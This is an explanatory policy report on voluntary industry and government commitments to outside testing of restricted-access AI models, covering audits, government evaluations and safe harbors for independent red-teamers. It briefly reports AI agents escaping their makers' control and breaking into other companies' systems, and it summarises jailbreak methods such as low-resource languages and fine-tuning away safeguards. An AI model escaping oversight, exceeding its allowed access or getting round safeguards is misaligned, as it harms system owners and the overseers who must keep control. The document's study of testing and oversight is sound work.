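# Voluntary commitments to independent testing of restricted-access generative AI systems

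## Restricted-access AI systems and the promises made about testing them

A generative AI system produces text, images, computer code or other material in response to a user's request. Its core is a model made up of weights, a vast set of learned numbers that determine how the system responds. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines and alter it. Some developers publish their weights, as Meta had done for some of its most advanced models by 2023. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* (Ee and O'Brien, 2023), written for the research organisation GovAI, noted that most of the other leading companies were more reticent about releasing theirs. A restricted-access system is one whose weights are not public and which outsiders can use only on the developer's terms, if at all. Many of the most capable systems are restricted-access, so what the public learns about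 their dangers depends largely on what their developers let other people examine.

Those other people are either evaluators or independent researchers. An evaluator is an organisation that a developer or a government invites to test a model or check safety practices. An independent researcher tests without an invitation, usually as an ordinary user. Either may red-team a system, which means deliberately trying to make it fail or cause harm in order to find its weaknesses. Testing is independent if the developer neither employs the testers nor controls their conclusions. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that does this work, describes such tests as a snapshot of what a system can do and where it is vulnerable. Its researchers think the science is not yet mature enough for a test to certify a system as safe, but they consider outside testing critical for spurring companies'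 safety efforts.

Since 2023 developers have made a series of voluntary commitments about testing, that is, public promises that no law required of them.

### Sold, vetted and internal models

Developers restrict access in three main ways. They sell the use of a model through an interface (a website, an app, or a connection that lets a customer's software send requests to the developer's servers), release a model only to approved organisations, or keep it for their own staff. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, was using all three in November 2026.

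Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents the two as the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards (the training, filters and monitoring that stop a model from helping with harmful requests) on cybersecurity and biology, and Anthropic offers it to all users. Any paying customer can therefore test it, within limits. When Fable's filters flag a request, an older model usually answers instead (Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology), according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). So someone testing how much Fable could help a hacker may be reading Opus 4.8's output.

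Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids users to bypass its guardrails "without prior authorization from Anthropic", for instance by jailbreaking (wording a request so that the model gives harmful answers it should refuse). The company may suspend or end the access of anyone it suspects of a violation. Users who come across a harmful answer by accident can report it by email or with a button, but deliberately seeking one without permission breaks the policy. Anthropic authorises some testing through bug bounty programs, which reward outsiders for finding faults. Its transparency page lists these programs, some of which cover the guardrails.

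Mythos has looser safeguards, and Anthropic vets the people who want them. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three tiers of access for security work. Individuals, including independent researchers, can apply only for the lowest, Defense Access, and need a government photo ID. Red Team Access covers up to 75 people and is for organisations whose testers attack computer systems with the owners' permission. It lets them use Mythos to red-team other systems, but not to red-team Mythos itself. Specialized Access covers up to 25 people and is for teams testing systems such as power grids, after a review in which the US government takes part. The Usage Policy, including its jailbreaking clause, applies in full at every tier, and Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees a violation.

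Outside evaluators examined the model itself before its release. Help Net Security names AISI, Frontier Design and METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California.

Both products had models behind them that no customer could use. Over eleven weeks in 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and learned of three unreleased systems, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training them between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, identifies Mythos 5.2 as a variant of Model 3, which leaves Model 4 inside the company. Independent researchers have no way to test a system like that. Evaluators can learn about it only if the company lets them, and even then they may get data and interviews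 more readily than access to the model.

### Why developers restrict access

Misuse is the reason developers give most prominently for restricting access. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* warns that people could use the model's skills to "create wide-reaching cyberattacks or build dangerous bioweapons". Another reason is timing. In April 2026 Anthropic gave an earlier Mythos model to a small group of organisations that secure critical software. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that this gave them time to fix weaknesses before similar models spread. The reasoning is sound but incomplete. A request for a working cyberattack reads the same whether it comes from a criminal or from a researcher checking whether the model will comply, so a filter that stops the criminal also stops the researcher. Testers also need to know what a model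 can do without its safeguards, because safeguards fail, but developers have the most reason to withhold that version.

Theft takes two forms. A rival or a foreign state could steal the weights, and Ee and O'Brien report that senior American officials, including the then head of the National Security Agency, had warned leading AI companies about this. The usual defence is to let very few employees near the weights, which also prevents outside scientists from studying the model's internal workings. The other form is distillation, in which someone trains a new model on the answers of an existing one. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic told customers the techniques it uses in Fable 5.2 had cut the data distillers collected by 90% to 99%. One of its defences stops users from editing the model's earlier context to extract its reasoning. This presumably also stops researchers from editing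 the context to see how the model behaves after an altered history. A safety test that sends tens of thousands of automated requests can also look much like distillation from the server's side.

Trade secrets matter most for what happens inside the company. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators disclose that Anthropic could redact any non-public information before publication, and that it removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He called the details commercially sensitive and added that publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the dangers METR worries about. He accepted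 that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. Commercial and safety reasons both favor redaction here, and an outsider cannot tell how much each influenced the decision.

Companies also have a commercial reason to restrict access. They sell it, and releasing the weights would give away the product. Fable and Mythos cost $8 per million tokens (fragments of words) of input and $40 per million tokens of output. A test of 10,000 questions with answers of 2,000 tokens each would cost $800 for the answers alone. That is negligible for a government institute but a considerable sum for a doctoral student, and tests in which the model works on a task for hours cost far more.

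### The White House commitments of 2023

On July 21, 2023 the Biden administration announced commitments by seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, has eight points, and OpenAI published the same list under its own name. The companies promised to:

1. red-team their models, internally and externally, for misuse, societal risks and national security dangers;
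2. work toward sharing information about risks, and about attempts to get round safeguards, with one another and with governments;
3. protect unreleased weights against hackers and insiders;
4. encourage outsiders to find and report faults;
5. develop watermarks or similar means of showing that AI generated a sound or an image;
6. publish reports on what their models can do, where they fall short and what they suit;
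7. give priority to research on societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. build advanced systems that help with problems such as climate change and cancer.

Points one, two and four bear directly on outside testing. Under point one, the companies agreed to build a red-teaming regime "drawing on independent domain experts, for all major public releases" of new models in scope, which leaves out models that never leave the company. Under point two, they agreed to "work toward information sharing among companies and governments", but the only definite step was to set up or join a forum. Four of the seven (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) launched one, the Frontier Model Forum, five days later. Under point four, they agreed to "incent third-party discovery and reporting of issues and vulnerabilities", which they could do with prizes, contests or an existing bug bounty program.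 They did not promise not to act against researchers who test outside such a program.

In July 2023 the companies limited every commitment that mentions particular models to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and listed GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 among the models that set that frontier. These commitments therefore excluded every model the public could use on the day of the announcement. Whether they cover later models depends on the meaning of "current". If it refers to July 2023, most strong models released since then are covered. If the frontier moves with each release, only a model more powerful than every rival's is covered, and a company that never took the lead could keep releasing systems without any commitment to red-team them or report on them.

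A second group of companies signed a revised version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, in September 2023. It compares new models with "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment". This is a clear improvement, because a developer far behind the leaders now takes on the duties whenever a new model surpasses its own previous best. Smaller and cheaper models are still exempt, however many people use them. Read literally, the word "produced" also allows a company that has already trained a stronger model for internal use to release a weaker one without taking on the duties, whereas the July wording compares new models with released ones. This looks like a drafting accident, but the situation was no longer hypothetical by the autumn of 2026. Anthropic, which had signed the July text, had finished training Model 4 before it released Mythos 5.2.

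The language also became looser in September, when the passages on red-teaming and information sharing gained the condition that they apply "in a manner consistent with privacy laws, regulations and contractual obligations". An exception for privacy law is reasonable, but one for contracts is more questionable because a company chooses which contracts to sign.

Both groups meant their promises to last until regulation covering substantially the same issues came into force. The White House called the July commitments "only a first step" toward binding obligations.

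### The Seoul commitments of 2024

On May 21, 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced the next round of commitments, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. AGORA, an archive of AI governance documents, has the full text in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Sixteen organisations agreed to them, including all seven companies from the July 2023 round and others such as Mistral AI from France, Samsung Electronics and Naver from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. More had joined by February 2025, when officials updated the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

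The signatories repeated all eight points of the 2023 list as current best practice. Each also promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025, naming the level of risk it would consider intolerable. If no precaution could keep a model below that level, the company would, as the UK government summarised it, "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". The scope is also wider than in 2023. The promises cover frontier models, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. They also extend risk assessment to the time before and during training, though only "as appropriate", so it could in principle cover models that are never released to customers.

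The text is much weaker on outside evaluation. Companies should consider the results of evaluations by independent third parties or governments, again "as appropriate". They must also explain "how, if at all, external actors" take part in assessing their models, their frameworks and their adherence to those frameworks. A company could keep that promise by stating that it involves nobody. The signatories also agreed to give "trusted actors", including their home governments, more detail than they give the public, but did not settle which detail or when. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025) examines that gap.

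### Four questions the promises leave open

Any promise about outside testing, including the accord that developers reached in September 2026, has to settle four matters that the 2023 and 2024 texts mostly leave to the companies.

The 2023 commitments call for independent experts but don't describe how a company should choose them or how many it needs. Anthropic lists AISI, METR and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) among its evaluators, but a company that hired one sympathetic consultant for a few hours could also claim to have kept the promise.

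Access for outside testers can mean anything from a chat window to the model's weights. Ee and O'Brien pointed out in 2023 that the commitments did not specify whether outsiders would see the final model or an earlier version that might still change. With Mythos 5.2, METR tested an early version, which according to the passage thezvi quotes was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released. That made the test stricter, but neither text would have prevented METR from being given a weaker version than the one released.

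Under the 2023 text, the developer writes the public report, which includes tests of dangerous capabilities only "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose", as judged by the developer. The Seoul signatories made a further exception for sensitive commercial information where the harm of disclosing it would outweigh the benefit to society. Neither document gives testers a right to publish. METR's own terms with Anthropic gave it a narrow right to disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on the missing material.

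Neither document appoints anyone to check that companies keep their word, although outside researchers have since tried to score the companies on the 2023 list. At the earlier Bletchley summit, four major developers had agreed to open their systems to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given Britain's AISI that access, according to a Politico story cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). When Computer Weekly asked the responsible ministry whether voluntary commitments were enough, given those problems, the ministry replied that the agreements reached in Seoul "speak for themselves".

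## The case for voluntary commitments with auditors the companies choose

The US administration and several of the leading American developers want companies to promise outside checks of their safety work and to choose the auditors themselves. The fullest version of this approach is a one-page accord that six companies signed at the White House on September 29, 2026. Supporters argue that nobody yet knows enough to write good rules for these systems, and that companies can begin useful checks in the meantime.

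### Why supporters prefer promises to rules

Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, gave an early version of the argument from speed. Rules written too soon could rest on mistaken ideas about the risks and obstruct progress, while waiting could leave people in great danger. He thought research would eventually resolve the uncertainty but could easily take decades. He proposed that AI companies develop commitments the way they build products, by publishing a rough version, trying to follow it, and revising it when they notice problems. These would be if-then commitments, in which a company promises a particular precaution if a model turns out to have a particular dangerous ability.

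Karnofsky accepted that such commitments would often be vague and poorly justified at first. He suggested that critics look instead at how often a company revises them and whether it lists its open questions and eventually settles them. This test is fair and demanding, and his argument does not support a commitment that stays vague for years.

Supporters also point to the companies' expertise. The National Law Review noted that they "possess technical knowledge that regulators and outsiders may not have". A regulation that prescribed every safeguard could soon be obsolete, whereas a general requirement to have effective controls and outside tests might stay useful for longer. Dean Ball, who helped draft the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan as a White House adviser, made a related case against licensing in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* in April 2026. He doubted that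 a single licensing body modelled on the Food and Drug Administration could understand all the risks of a general-purpose technology, and he expected both the industry and its opponents to put political pressure on such a body. He wanted private organisations such as METR and Apollo Research to inspect the big developers and check their claims about safeguards.

Companies' expertise is a better reason to let them design controls than to let them choose auditors. A developer's engineers may know better than any official how to filter requests about pathogens, but that does not make the company especially skilled at choosing an impartial inspector. Ball did not say who should choose the inspectors. He also thought laissez-faire was unlikely to work and wanted a national transparency standard, so he supports only part of this position.

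The last argument is that confidentiality can give auditors deeper access than a public process would. If an auditor's report goes only to the company's directors, the company has less reason to hide unreleased models and internal data. The drawback is that the public learns little, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment showed.

### The accord of September 2026

The accord's full title is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general. According to the Indian news agency ANI, President Trump signed it alongside Google's Sundar Pichai, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, OpenAI's Greg Brockman, xAI's Elon Musk and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Amazon, Microsoft and Inflection signed the White House list of July 2023 but not the accord. The law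 firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that the text is written as if on behalf of everyone who trains or deploys frontier models, a much larger group than the six signatories.

The meeting followed months of incidents in which AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) had escaped their makers' control and broken into other companies' systems. Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing" (Associated Press, *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety*, 2026). The companies responded with four layers of controls and audits.

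The first layer is internal controls. Each company promised to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to ensure that they do not hack into computer systems. This duty applies during training as well as after release, so unlike the 2023 red-teaming promise, it covers models that never leave the company.

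The second layer is a team inside the company that checks whether the controls work and makes sure problems get fixed. Banks, manufacturers and healthcare companies also separate the people who run a safeguard from the people who judge it.

In the third layer, each company must "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", who assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". The auditor's subject is thus the company's controls, and the company decides what it intends them to do. Suppose a developer builds a monitor to flag questions about fifty listed toxins. An auditor could confirm that it catches all fifty and report that it operates as intended, even if the model freely helps with a fifty-first. An auditor who red-teamed the model directly would also satisfy the text, so the company can choose between a test of its paperwork and a test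 of its system. (Companies have made separate pledges about evaluators who work inside them for weeks or months.)

The fourth layer is an independent committee of the board, which receives reports from the internal team and the outside auditor and ensures that the company deals with what they find. The National Law Review considers this potentially significant because a company can have enormous financial reasons to release a model quickly, even when tests have found unresolved risks. The committee brings those risks to people whose job is to oversee the managers. But the signatories did not say what the committee must do when an auditor finds something serious. Under the Seoul commitments of 2024, companies promised not to release a model if they could not keep it below their own limit of intolerable risk. The four layers include no such promise.

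The signatories also left out most of what an outsider would need to judge the audits. They set no standards for what auditors must test or how, and no rules on auditors' qualifications or independence. According to Business Today's *Trump's AI push*, companies may choose their own evaluators and decide whether to publish the findings, and they face no specified penalty for breaking their commitments. No federal agency supervises compliance. The publication terms are weaker than those of July 2023, when the companies promised public reports on their most powerful new models. The four layers also include nothing about researchers who test without an invitation.

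The National Law Review calls these omissions understandable in a short voluntary agreement, but also the framework's main weakness. Trump described the accord as "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution". It has no legal force of its own, though that doesn't settle whether the Federal Trade Commission could act against a company that broke such a public promise. The signatories wrote that they would carry out the controls whether or not a law required them, and that it might make sense to write them into law "over time".

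Supporters can reply that the details were meant to come later, since the companies also agreed to meet regularly and develop standards. The first results came within about two months. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies accepted dates for each layer at a meeting on December 3, 2026. By December 31 they are to form the internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place. By January 31, 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they "will aim to" have the board committee meet to review compliance.

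That is quick compared with legislation, and it is the kind of revision Karnofsky hoped for. But the deadline for hiring an auditor falls a month before the deadline for the minimum standards, so an auditor who starts work in early January may have nothing firm to audit against. The standards are also internal, so six companies could end up with six different sets, in which case an auditor's approval would mean something different at each company.

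### Government testing by agreement

The US government also tests models with their developers' consent, through CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. CAISI's first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, date from August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. On May 5, 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement from its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST also said that CAISI had renegotiated the earlier agreements to reflect directives from the commerce secretary and the AI Action Plan.

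The agreements let CAISI test models before and after release and carry out joint research. NIST reported that developers "frequently" supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. When a model no longer refuses requests, a tester can measure whether it could write a working cyberattack. Ordinary users of a system like Fable have no way to do this. Developers' willingness to hand over these versions is good evidence that testers get access by agreeing to confidentiality.

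Evaluators from other parts of the government may take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, and the agreements support testing in classified settings. This complicates the argument from expertise, because companies know more about their models but officials presumably know more about weapons programmes and foreign hackers, and a good test in those areas needs both.

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased state-of-the-art models. Developers have therefore repeatedly given the government access without a law requiring it. NIST did not say how thorough the evaluations were or how often they led a developer to change or delay a model. The announcement refers to "driving voluntary product improvements", which leaves each company to decide how to respond to the findings.

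The renegotiation shows that such agreements are both flexible and fragile. A new administration could bring the testing into line with its priorities without asking Congress, and a later one could narrow it just as easily.

### The June 2026 order and the unpublished framework

Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at finding security holes pushed the White House to go further. Business Standard's *Trump orders US agencies to partner with AI firms on cyber defence* describes how the resulting executive order became milder before Trump signed it. Officials had discussed making government approval of new models mandatory, and an earlier draft gave the government 90 days to review a model. Trump called off a signing ceremony in late May, saying he "didn't like certain aspects" and worried about competition with China. His former AI adviser David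 Sacks had reportedly raised objections with him in person. The order Trump signed on June 2 made participation voluntary and limited the review to 30 days.

Under *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), government agencies develop classified tests of how well a model can hack and set the threshold above which it counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify. A developer may ask whether a model under development meets the threshold and may then give the government access to it, under rules protecting confidentiality and intellectual property. The developer and the government may also choose together which "trusted partners" receive the model early, so that these partners can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

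The order counts the 30 days back from the planned release to other trusted partners. That normally comes before public release, which news reports generally gave as the end of the period. Officials could therefore see a model like Mythos before even its first approved customers do. However, the threshold concerns only hacking, so the order would not cover a model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at helping to design pathogens.

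The order gave the agencies 60 days to design the framework, and a White House official said they had met the deadline, Stanciuc (2026) reported on August 4 in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. The official gave no details of the framework, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. That same day, officials told a handful of invited companies that the administration would not publish the framework but would hold a public event to promote it, people familiar with the meeting told Semafor. More than a month later the text was still secret, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on September 10. The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September, but the administration then declined to produce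 key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

There is a reasonable case for keeping the benchmarks secret. Developers who knew the questions could train their models to do well or badly on them, and attackers might learn something from them. There is much less reason to stop companies from reading the terms on which they would take part, or to stop the public from knowing who receives the results. The White House did not answer Semafor's question about its reasons. The secrecy also harms the scheme itself, because a voluntary programme depends on companies choosing to join. Semafor reported worries in the industry that companies left out of the briefing would not opt in because they knew too little about it.

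### Doubts among supporters of a light touch

Some of the sharpest criticism of the administration's approach has come from opponents of heavy regulation. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was concocting a "de facto licensing regime" behind closed doors. He expected it to be "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than anything under President Biden. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) makes a similar point more neutrally, describing the order as "voluntary in form" but noting that it also builds lasting institutions, including the NSA's benchmarks and a review period before release.

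A voluntary review can become a licence in practice without any change in the law. The government buys AI systems and helps to choose who receives covered models early, so a developer may fear losing contracts or goodwill if it refuses a review. The fear has some basis. Business Standard reports that the defence secretary moved to remove Anthropic from military work after a dispute over the company's limits on how its models could be used. That dispute had nothing to do with testing, and the NSA went on working with Anthropic, but it showed that the government may try to take work away from a developer that displeases it.

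The order directly addresses Thierer's concern by stating that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This limits what agencies can formally demand, but it does little about informal pressure, which needs no authorisation. While the framework stays secret, outsiders have little chance of learning whether any company has felt such pressure. Publishing the framework's terms would address Thierer's concern better than the clause does.

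Crowell & Moring warns that the accord may raise antitrust problems, because its signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and competitors would be jointly deciding how to develop their products. Plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. On antitrust, a voluntary arrangement may be riskier for companies than a legal duty, since a company that follows a statute has not made an agreement with its rivals.

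In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) of the libertarian Cato Institute calls the accord "in many ways a positive step". He welcomes its flexibility and the fact that companies can choose their own auditors, who need no government licence, but objects that the role of government remains undefined. Speaking to the Associated Press, Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology non-profit, raised the same problem, asking what government testing is for if the largest companies are to set up their own evaluation systems and hire outside evaluators.

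Ball's article suggests that government specialists test for national security risks, where they have secret knowledge, and that private organisations check companies' claims about everything else. CAISI's agreements already fit the government's role, but the centre's condition is a weak point. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that the centre, which the administration has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Officials had recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. Some observers thought this might bring the centre more prominence and money, while others feared that the White House would alter or mute its findings to please the industry. OpenAI had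 asked policymakers to give the centre more funding and support, so at least one signatory does not regard hired auditors as a replacement for it.

The government took on another task in October 2026, when the centre, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA issued ten voluntary practices for developers whose AI agents act without instruction during training or testing, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The practices include notifying the government and confirming that an agent is contained before it resumes work. The administration may define its role more fully in a report on AI's risks and opportunities, which Trump's new interagency Super Intelligence Force is due to deliver around the start of February 2027. By then the companies should have hired their auditors and set their own minimum standards.

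## The case for protecting researchers who test without an invitation

The accord's auditors and CAISI's testers all work by invitation. Many academics who study AI systems think that invited testers are too few, and too close to the companies, to find most faults. They want companies also to promise not to penalize uninvited researchers who follow agreed rules, a promise known as a safe harbor. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, March 2024) makes the fullest case for it. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in support, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025).

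A general-purpose model has millions of users, who use it in languages and for purposes that its developer never tried. By 2024 outsiders had found that people could get past GPT-4's safeguards by writing in languages with little text available for training, and that customers could remove a model's safeguards by training it further through the developer's own paid interface. A company's safety team is unlikely to test a language that none of its members speaks, and a larger pool of testers is more likely to include someone who speaks it.

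The same findings can also be used to argue against protection, since outsiders made them while restrictive terms were in force. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, a memo to Congress, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) reply that much of this work comes from laboratories with direct connections to the companies they test, and that thousands of less connected researchers may not want to take the risk. This is plausible, but the number of tests that were never run can't be measured.

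A separate problem is that a company can pick friendly testers. Longpre and colleagues report that researchers had a strong impression that knowing OpenAI's staff helped applicants get into its programmes, while people without contacts might never hear back. Invited testers may also do very little testing. Some members of OpenAI's red-teaming network take part for as little as five to ten hours a year, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*, published in January 2026.

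### How an ordinary safety test breaks the rules

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a chatbot will explain how to build a weapon if she disguises the request as fiction. To open an account, she must accept terms of service, including a usage policy that forbids both requests for dangerous instructions and attempts to get round the filters. She can find out whether the safeguards hold only by trying to break them, so the test itself violates the policy. In 2024 Longpre and colleagues found prohibitions of this kind at OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta and Midjourney, among others.

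The company's monitoring may then flag her account, and the company may suspend it without giving a reason. She probably needs the same account for the rest of her research, so she loses more than one experiment. Longpre and colleagues knew of suspensions by OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney during public-interest research. They withheld most details to protect the researchers' anonymity, but described one case. Reid Southen, an artist and a co-author of their paper, had helped to show that Midjourney's image generator had what he called a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning. Suspensions without refunds can quickly cost a researcher hundreds of dollars, and blanket bans on credit cards and email addresses make it hard to start again. Midjourney also warned in its terms that if users' deliberate copyright infringement cost it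 money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

The legal risk comes mainly from two American laws. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986 lets a company sue someone who enters its computers without authorisation or exceeds the access it has granted. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 forbids bypassing technical locks that control access to copyrighted works. It is unclear when a cleverly worded prompt would violate either law. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. But Ilona Cohen, chief legal and policy officer of the bug bounty company HackerOne, told CyberScoop that this policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research".

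It is hard to say how much this deters people. Longpre and colleagues name no safety researcher whom an AI developer had sued. Their nearest example is OpenAI's allegation that The New York Times, which was already suing it over copyright, had hacked its model while gathering evidence for the case. They also describe OpenAI's enforcement as often lax. Their evidence of a chilling effect comes from informal conversations with colleagues, some of whom chose milder attacks to study or shared findings only with people they knew. They concede that this sample leaves out everyone who gave up beforehand. On this evidence, researchers had more reason to fear losing an account than being sued.

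### The two commitments of March 2024

Longpre and colleagues proposed a separate promise for each risk. Under the legal safe harbor, a company promises not to sue over good-faith research that follows its vulnerability disclosure policy, the published rules on how outsiders may test a system and report its faults. Earlier safe harbors typically covered security faults such as unauthorised access to accounts. This one would cover any fault, including any output that the usage policy forbids. Most importantly, the company can't be the sole judge of good faith, so in a dispute the researcher must have the chance to justify her conduct in court.

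Even if a company keeps its promise not to sue researchers, they can still face criminal prosecution, and in some countries knowingly generating certain images is a crime whatever the purpose. Longpre and colleagues therefore ask governments for separate protection against criminal charges.

The technical safe harbor protects the researcher's account, and a company could provide it in two ways. It could let universities, non-profits or a public body decide who counts as a researcher. The paper suggests starting with the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), a US government pilot through which AI developers donate credits to researchers. Each partner would authorise its own people and be responsible for any misuse traced to its access keys, the codes that identify who is sending requests. Meta had already used the University of Michigan as an intermediary for research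 on its social media data. A company unwilling to share control could choose the researchers itself but publish its criteria, give applicants a decision with reasons by a deadline, and offer an appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer.

An appendix to the paper combines the two. Before starting, a researcher registers her name, institution, access key, timetable and the forbidden topics she intends to test. If the company's monitoring later flags her account and she has not registered, the company can suspend it. If she has registered, the company checks whether her institution is recognised, whether the violations match her registered plan, and whether she has broken the disclosure rules. The company can still suspend an account that passes these checks, but it must then explain its decision to the institution, and she can appeal. The suggested time limit is about 30 days.

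In return, researchers must obey the law, report a fault to the company before publishing it, allow an agreed time for repairs, and follow stricter rules for the most dangerous exploits. The proposal's summary for the Knight First Amendment Institute adds that they must protect people's privacy and avoid harming users or disrupting the company's business. Anyone who breaks these rules loses the protection. The terms are demanding, but they do not require researchers to agree with the company about what their results mean.

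### What companies offered in 2024

Longpre and colleagues compared the policies of seven developers and found that none had a full legal safe harbor for safety research. Anthropic and Meta protected some security research but reserved "final and sole discretion" over who was acting in good faith. Cohere allowed deliberate attacks on its system if testers immediately reported any forbidden output, though it made no explicit legal promise. OpenAI came closest to a full safe harbor. After reading a draft of the paper, it extended its existing protection to academic research on model safety, although the scope remained ambiguous. That is some evidence that criticism alone can change a policy. Protection against account suspension was weaker still. Only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney had any process for appealing a suspension, and only Google and Inflection gave users even a partial explanation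 when they blocked something.

Some developers also ran researcher access programmes, which gave selected outsiders free credits or a closer look at a released model. Harrington and Vermeulen (2024) examined these and related policies in *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, a study supported by the Mozilla Foundation. They reviewed documents and interviewed researchers about six developers: OpenAI, Google, Cohere, Anthropic, Midjourney and Inflection. They left out Meta because anyone could download its Llama 2 model and test it without an account, and many researchers preferred to work on it for the same reason.

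The study found that developers controlled admission and could therefore favor research that suited their priorities or threatened their business less. OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection had invited outside experts to test models before release, and at Anthropic and Inflection the experts' specialties matched the company's concerns, particularly biosecurity. Rigorous testing was expensive because it can take many automated requests, and only some developers subsidized it, either directly or through NAIRR. The study concluded that legal risk might still discourage research despite existing safe harbors, and recommended broader safe harbors, faster appeals for researchers and subsidized access.

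Credit programmes help researchers who can't afford to test, but they don't address the fears of those who can pay and are worried about the consequences. Those researchers need a safe harbor, and so do researchers whom a company has rejected for credits.

### What has changed since

The seven developers that signed the White House's voluntary commitments in July 2023 promised to encourage outsiders to find and report faults. Almost a year later, Klyman and colleagues judged that few had kept that promise, and reported that several companies had said they would not change their policies until the government forced them to. In February 2025, Stanford HAI repeated the finding that no major developer comprehensively protected outside evaluation.

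The two leading American developers still select or authorise most outside testing of their models' safeguards. OpenAI chooses members of its red-teaming network from applicants and decides which of them to use for each project, CyberScoop reported. Researchers can also apply to a separate OpenAI programme for work on safety and misuse. In its disclosure policy, Anthropic defined good faith as testing information systems solely to find a reportable vulnerability, and asked researchers not to reveal a flaw without notifying the company. Anthropic described this request as coordination over timing and said that it supported researchers' right to publish. But its usage policy still forbids jailbreaking without prior authorisation. A researcher who breaks into a company server may therefore have clearer protection than one who jailbreaks Claude.

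The most concrete step was the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, which HackerOne (2026), a company that sells security services, launched on January 20, 2026. It is a standard statement that HackerOne's customers can adopt. Adopters promise not to take legal action over good-faith AI research, to grant limited exemptions from restrictive terms of service, and to support researchers if someone else pursues a claim over authorised work. The statement covers research on how AI models behave, including attempts to bypass their safeguards. A separate, older HackerOne statement covers ordinary security testing.

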